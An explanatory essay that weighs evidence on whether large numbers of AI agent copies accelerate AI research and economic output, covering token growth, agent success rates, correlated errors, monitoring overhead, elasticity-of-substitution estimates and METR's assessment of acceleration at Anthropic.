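OpenRouter, a company that passes its customers' requests to many AI models, reports in *State of AI, 2026* (2026) that it handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, 46 times as many. Agents' share of the tokens rose from 19% to 79%. These figures imply that agents used about 190 times as many tokens as a year earlier, while all other use grew about 12-fold.

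A single platform can grow by attracting customers from its rivals. Epoch AI cites estimates that token use across all providers is growing about 10× a year, still much faster than the growth in capacity it projects. Token counts also don't measure model size, and a shift towards smaller models would let the total grow quickly on the same chips. But Anthropic had already reduced how much customers could use its models at peak hours, which suggests that some of the best models were in short supply.

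OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the API prices outside developers pay. Each researcher in the top tenth by usage was using more than $7,000 worth a day. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a chart in which the median was about $150 a day in June, stayed almost flat into July and then climbed to around $600 by late August. His best guess for the cause of the rise is that researchers had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

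Epoch AI estimated in October that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. It fitted a trend whose growth rate could change at certain dates, so the estimate applies only to the most recent period. In November, OpenAI put the median at $2,400 a day, four times the August figure, which is consistent with a doubling time of a month or slightly longer.

Growth like this comes mostly from OpenAI giving agents a larger share of the compute it already has. If agents used 1% of the company's compute and their use doubled every month, they would be using all of it in less than seven months. After that, their use could grow only as fast as OpenAI's total compute, unless each task took less compute. Suppose 2,000 researchers each used $2,400 of compute a day, or about $1.75 billion a year in total. Another year of monthly doublings would bring that to about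 $7 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world was on course to spend on AI chips and data centres in 2026.

Companies rarely have many idle chips, so agents usually take chips from other work. In August, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run Astra for security reasons. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in one group of training jobs fell by 59%, but OpenAI found that other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A company can move compute between uses in days, which allows a sudden surge in copies but doesn't add any compute. Whether extra AI researchers speed up progress when they compete with experiments for chips is a separate question.

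The headline figures can also make the AI workforce sound larger than it is. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours, so this is about 25 hours of agent time, or roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher. Fortune (2026) reports that a few people comfortably ran many agents while most were more hesitant.

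### What agents can finish without help

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the research tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These percentages cover tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and the researchers may have kept the harder ones for themselves. In OpenAI's earlier figures, an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company left out tasks with unclear outcomes. A human intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. High-level planning accounted for very little of the agents' output.

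An independent test gave a less favourable result. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November study in which Kelly Hong gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

Low success rates limit how much people gain from extra copies. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, and the person has to redo every failed attempt. If p is the agent's success rate, the average time the person spends on each task is

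1/3 + 3·(1 − p) hours

| Success rate | Human hours per task | Tasks per person, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.6 | 1.2× |
| 46% | 2.0 | 1.5× |
| 79% | 1.0 | 3.1× |
| 100% | 0.33 | 9× |

This overstates the harm from failures, since a short correction often gets an agent back on course. But even with perfect agents, one person who checks everything gets nine times as much done, whether the company has a thousand copies or a million. To exceed that, people have to check faster or check less of the work.

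### Shared errors and coordination

Ten copies of one AI model have the same weights, so if one misapplies a building code when checking a bridge design, the others probably will too. Engineers with different training may notice different faults in the same design. Some randomness in selecting words makes the copies' answers vary, but it doesn't add to what the model learned in training.

A standard formula shows how much this matters when people average many estimates. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, averaging n copies is as accurate as averaging

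n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand copies are worth only about five independent estimators, and no number of copies is worth more. This affects uses in which copies check or vote on the same answer. A thousand copies working on a thousand different invoices still do a thousand times the work, although a mistake they share may then appear on every invoice.

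Using several models helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Large projects also require copies to work together. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might need to exchange information, while a thousand form almost 500,000. Human organisations deal with this by putting managers in charge of small teams, and AI teams can do the same, but every message uses tokens and creates another chance for misunderstanding. Some work also can't be divided among copies. If a tenth of a job must be done in sequence, even an unlimited number of copies can finish the job no more than ten times as fast as one.

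Researchers from Google and MIT measured these effects in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) by comparing single agents with several kinds of team. On a financial analysis task that agents could easily divide, a team with a coordinator scored 81% higher than one agent. On tasks that required planning in sequence, every kind of team scored 39 to 70% lower than one agent. The experiments used 2025 models and fairly small teams, and later models may coordinate better. Still, the results make it risky to assume that output rises in proportion to the number of copies.

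### Replacing human checks

AI systems can do some of the checking, but this also takes compute. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its agents added roughly 20% to the compute they used, according to The Rundown AI, a newsletter. With that overhead, chips that could have run 120 agents can run only 100. If the monitor is a copy of the model it monitors, it may also miss the errors that model misses.

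Automatic tests are more reliable where they exist. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues gave a model 250 attempts at fixing each of a set of real software faults. It fixed 56% of them at least once, compared with 16% when it had a single attempt. Tests could identify the working repairs, so nobody had to read the failed ones. For problems without such tests, the researchers tried choosing the most common answer or having another model pick the best one. The gains from these methods levelled off after a few hundred attempts, even though the model kept producing correct answers that they did not select.

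## Estimates of what happens when one input outgrows the others

The output gained from extra copies of AI software depends on the elasticity of substitution between software and the other inputs, written σ (sigma). If software gets 1% cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 2% more software per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 0.5% more, because extra software is of little use without people, the elasticity is 0.5.

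Economists often assume that the elasticity stays the same however the mix of inputs changes. Output is then

Y = [a·X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)·Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

X is software, Z is everything else, and a is the weight on software. If the weights are equal (a = 0.5) and both inputs start at 1, output also starts at 1. If software then grows 100-fold and nothing else changes, output depends on σ. With σ at 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so output is 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or 1.98. With σ at 2, the exponent is 0.5 and output is (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)², or about 30. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches Y = X^0.5·Z^0.5, which gives 10.

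| Growth in software | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.33× | 1.41× | 1.46× |
| 10× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 100× | 1.98× | 10× | 30× |
| 10,000× | 2.0× | 100× | 2,550× |

When software only doubles, the elasticity of substitution between software and other inputs hardly matters. A bridge company with twice as many copies of its design model can compare more designs, so it gains something even if its builders are busy. With 10,000 times as many copies, it gains enormously if software can also do the builders' work. If software can't, the company gains almost nothing beyond what the first hundredfold increase gave it. Data from an economy whose inputs grew at similar rates are therefore weak evidence about the effects of a huge imbalance.

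### Weak links in the American economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this formula to tasks. They assume that one task is a poor replacement for another (σ = 0.5), but that a machine can fully replace a person within a task. For example, a tractor can replace a ploughman, but extra ploughing can't make up for a missed harvest. They call such tasks weak links because the ones that improve slowest limit total output.

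To estimate how much of past growth came from automation, they used US government statistics on output, capital, labour and pay. The data covered private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture over nearly the same period, and four other industries from 1987 to 2017. No agency records what share of tasks machines do, so they asked an OpenAI research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when each was automated. Its answers imply that machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did each year.

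A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving faster than a person would have. Jones and Tonetti therefore split productivity growth as follows:

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

Baseline growth is what the economy would get if machines improved only as fast as people. To find it, Jones and Tonetti start from a measure of labour productivity that grew 2.4% a year. Workers moving into the tasks that machines hadn't taken added twice the automation rate, or 3.4% a year, if σ is 0.5. This is more than 2.4%, so baseline growth must have been negative, at about −0.9% a year. Overall productivity grew 1.2% a year and capital's share of income was 35%, so machines must have improved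 at least 6.2 percentage points a year faster than people.

If machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks, this method implies that annual growth would have been 1.5 percentage points lower, more than all the growth that occurred. The exact figure is sensitive to the estimated automation rate. If the true rate was half the AI tool's estimate, the machines' lead falls from 6.2 points to 1.2, and freezing automation would have removed 45% of growth instead of 134%. Jones and Tonetti call the paper "very preliminary" and identify this measurement as its weakest part.

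The choice of 0.5 for σ has some support. Surveys of research on capital and labour find a typical elasticity of about 0.5, which probably overstates the elasticity between tasks because it includes firms' freedom to automate more of them. Computers' share of income also fits a σ below 1, where an input that becomes abundant earns a smaller share. In the equal-weight example, a hundredfold expansion of software would cut its share from 50% to 1% with σ at 0.5, but raise it to 91% with σ at 2. Computers' share of US business income peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. But those computers mostly couldn't take over whole jobs, and an AI system that could might earn a rising share.

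With σ at 0.5, even an unlimited amount of one input multiplies output by only 1/(1 − s), where s is the input's initial share of costs. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so doing all of software's present tasks infinitely well would raise output by about 2%. If AI did the same for cognitive work worth a third of the economy, output would rise by 50%. That increase would be only 14% with σ at 0.25, but output would more than triple with σ at 0.75.

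Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, letting automation speed up as research advances. Output per person is only 4% above its previous trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. Growth later exceeds 5% a year. They try one version in which machines eventually do everything, one in which people always keep 3% of tasks, and one in between. All three give almost the same results for 75 years, although the first ends in explosive growth, as in other models with full automation.

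The slow start follows largely from fitting the model to the pace of automation since 1950. A single 25% rise in research productivity raises the projected gain by 2040 from 4% to 22%. The simulation is a reasonable forecast if AI continues the automation of the past 70 years, but it is much less relevant to AI systems that learn to do most jobs within a decade. Weak links would still exist then, but machines would replace them much faster.

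### Moving people to the tasks that remain

In the calculation where AI takes over a third of the economy's work, nobody who did that work moves to another task. Binder argues that these workers would move, making bottlenecks much less serious. If people still have to do one in 20 tasks, everyone whose job is automated can move to those tasks, so production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. Binder expects people to have found a way to automate the remaining tasks by then.

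The factor of 20 doesn't depend on a generous elasticity. It holds even if production needs every task in fixed proportions (σ = 0), provided that machines expand their own tasks 20-fold as well. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, if people equally good at every task move from the other 95% to the last 5%, and machines do unlimited amounts of the rest, output rises by a factor of

20^(1/(1−σ))

This factor is 20 when σ is 0 and 400 when σ is 0.5. If the displaced workers stayed idle, the factors would be 1 and 20. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on those workers being able to move to other work.

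The calculation also assumes that "one task in 20" means one-twentieth of working hours. If the hardest twentieth of tasks takes up a fifth of people's time, output can grow only fivefold before there are no more workers to do those tasks. Not everyone can do the remaining work, either. Suppose that work takes 5% of working hours and tasks must be done in fixed proportions. Output could grow 10.5-fold if half of the other workers could switch to it, but only 2.9-fold if a tenth could.

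**Retraining** takes time even for those who can switch. If the remaining task were electrical work, with four years of training and one apprentice for each qualified worker, the number of electricians would double every four years and reach 20 times the original number in 17 years. Binder's automated economy, growing at 0.59 per year, would need that many within about five years, when there would be only 2.4 times the original number. The delay would be much shorter for work that most adults could learn in a few weeks, or if AI guidance shortened training.

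Location matters most for work that people must do in person. A former accountant in Ohio could check bridge designs for a Texas firm from home, but would have to move to wire its data centre. If the tasks that need people all happen in a region with 10% of the country's workforce, and they already take up 5% of national working hours, they can at most double unless workers move there. Immigration rules make moving between countries even harder.

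Some tasks also can't be split among workers. Twenty inspectors can inspect 20 bridges as quickly as one inspector can inspect one, but observing a bridge through a winter takes a whole winter however many inspectors there are. Such tasks lengthen lead times without limiting how many projects can run in parallel. This is less serious than a shortage of workers, but it still slows a fast-growing economy. If every new machine and building needed a year of human approval before use, Binder's growth rate with robots and compute would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 per year under the formula for delays, and the doubling time would lengthen from 10.5 months to 17.

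Binder's strongest point may be that an industrial boom doesn't need every kind of work. People may want human babysitters and doctors, but factories that make factories don't need either, and the same is true of most jobs that seem hardest to automate for social reasons. The boom could still be slowed by a physical or legal task that machines can't do and only a few people can, such as repairing unusual equipment. A shortage of those people is likely in the first few years, even if Binder is right about the next twenty.

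### Can researchers make up for a shortage of compute?

AI companies face the same question in their own research. Researchers come up with ideas and use compute to run the experiments that test them. If AI systems supplied 100 times as much research labour but a company had the same number of chips for experiments, progress might speed up greatly or hardly at all.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. They gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations in all, each for one company in one year. If a company spends as little as it can on a given amount of research, then

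ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 2.58, which means a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute went with a roughly 380-fold rise in compute per employee. With an elasticity that high, extra researchers could make up for a lack of compute, for example by designing better small experiments.

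An improvement that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need experiments close in size to the latest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore re-estimated σ using the number of such experiments a company can run, which they measured by dividing its research compute by its training compute. The estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

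The answers differ because each operation was getting cheaper while each large experiment was getting more expensive. Companies were spending a growing share of their money on compute. If compute is measured in operations, they were switching to the cheaper input, so compute and labour look like substitutes. If it is measured in large experiments, they were spending more on something whose price kept rising, presumably because researchers couldn't do without it.

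In the equal-weight example, a hundredfold increase in labour with fixed compute would multiply research output by about 35 at an elasticity of 2.58, but wouldn't raise it at all at an elasticity of zero. The elasticity also affects whether AI could improve itself ever faster without more hardware. If the elasticity is above 1, it could do so as long as the returns to research effort also exceed 1, as in the growth models that automate research. The review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's estimates of these returns in three areas of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 and would be enough. If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed supply of compute eventually limits research effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

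Four companies are too few to show which assumption is right. Of the 27 observations, 11 come from DeepMind. Wages, staff and compute mostly rose together at these companies, so the observations carry much less information than 27 separate experiments. AI companies were also growing and changing strategy for many reasons besides the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using local wages, and got similar results.

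The data are also weak. Companies rarely reveal how much compute goes to research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments the same for every company in every year, so the data can't show how companies behaved when that number changed. Headcounts include sales and office staff, and some wage figures come from job advertisements.

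The two assumptions gave different answers in every check Whitfill and Wu ran, but the high estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute another way. They call the results qualitatively similar, but compute eventually becomes a bottleneck only if the value is below 1. That bottleneck could still be a long way off, because at 0.89 and equal weights, 100 times the labour would produce about seven times the research, compared with ten times at exactly 1.

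Later models distinguish more kinds of bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, training compute and human labour as separate possible limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines how AI labour replaces human labour in research, but leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. The review that cites Ho and Whitfill still calls the evidence on compute "mixed". Randomised trials, which Whitfill and Wu plan to run, could provide better evidence. A company could, for example, give some research teams extra compute and others extra AI help, then compare how much each group achieved.

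### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence from a working AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

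The estimate comes mainly from an internal index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. This could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

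METR tentatively guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic credited human research for the identifiable gains in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI has to speed up researchers by more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve through better software and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, though Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times. Software progress in turn depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and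 the elasticity is 1, research labour has to rise 4- to 9-fold.

The equal-weight formula shows how much this depends on the elasticity. The table gives the increase in research labour that would be needed if compute for experiments had stayed on its earlier path:

| Speed-up in software progress | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | impossible | 4× | 3.3× |
| 3× | impossible | 9× | 6.1× |

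If AI labour alone had caused a speed-up this large, research labour and compute would have to be easier to substitute for each other than Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate implies. But compute was growing too. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute doesn't explain the acceleration, though that doesn't show how much came from compute for *experiments*. If both labour and experiments had doubled relative to their earlier paths, software progress would have doubled whatever the elasticity of substitution between them.

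Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this is roughly what happened, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. The paper models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 and concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below half. For example, if labour and experiment compute rose by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of their combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44% for AI. That figure depends on how much extra experiment compute Anthropic's researchers actually got, and on whether to credit AI with compute that Anthropic added because AI made compute more useful. The model also assumes an elasticity of 1, so it can't help estimate the elasticity.

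Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." According to Cotra, the missing parts include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. METR also reported no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks too. METR's conclusions are more credible because it disclosed the cuts and took no payment for the work, but it also says that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations.

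According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally estimated that they were getting about 12 times as much done with internal models. That is close to the tenfold gain Cotra thinks is necessary now that the easier ideas are gone. Such self-reports are weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised questions about an earlier Anthropic survey, including what it had asked and how long people had spent answering. OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they attempted alone in October 2026, so even with a large average gain, some research tasks probably still have to wait for people.

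METR's doubling applies to tasks with clear answers, and progress elsewhere may be slower. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, a machine-learning test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, but there was too little early data to rule it out.

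To separate the effects of AI labour and compute, outsiders would need regular figures on how many of Anthropic's chips ran experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs. With both figures for several companies, economists could estimate the elasticity without guessing research compute from training compute.
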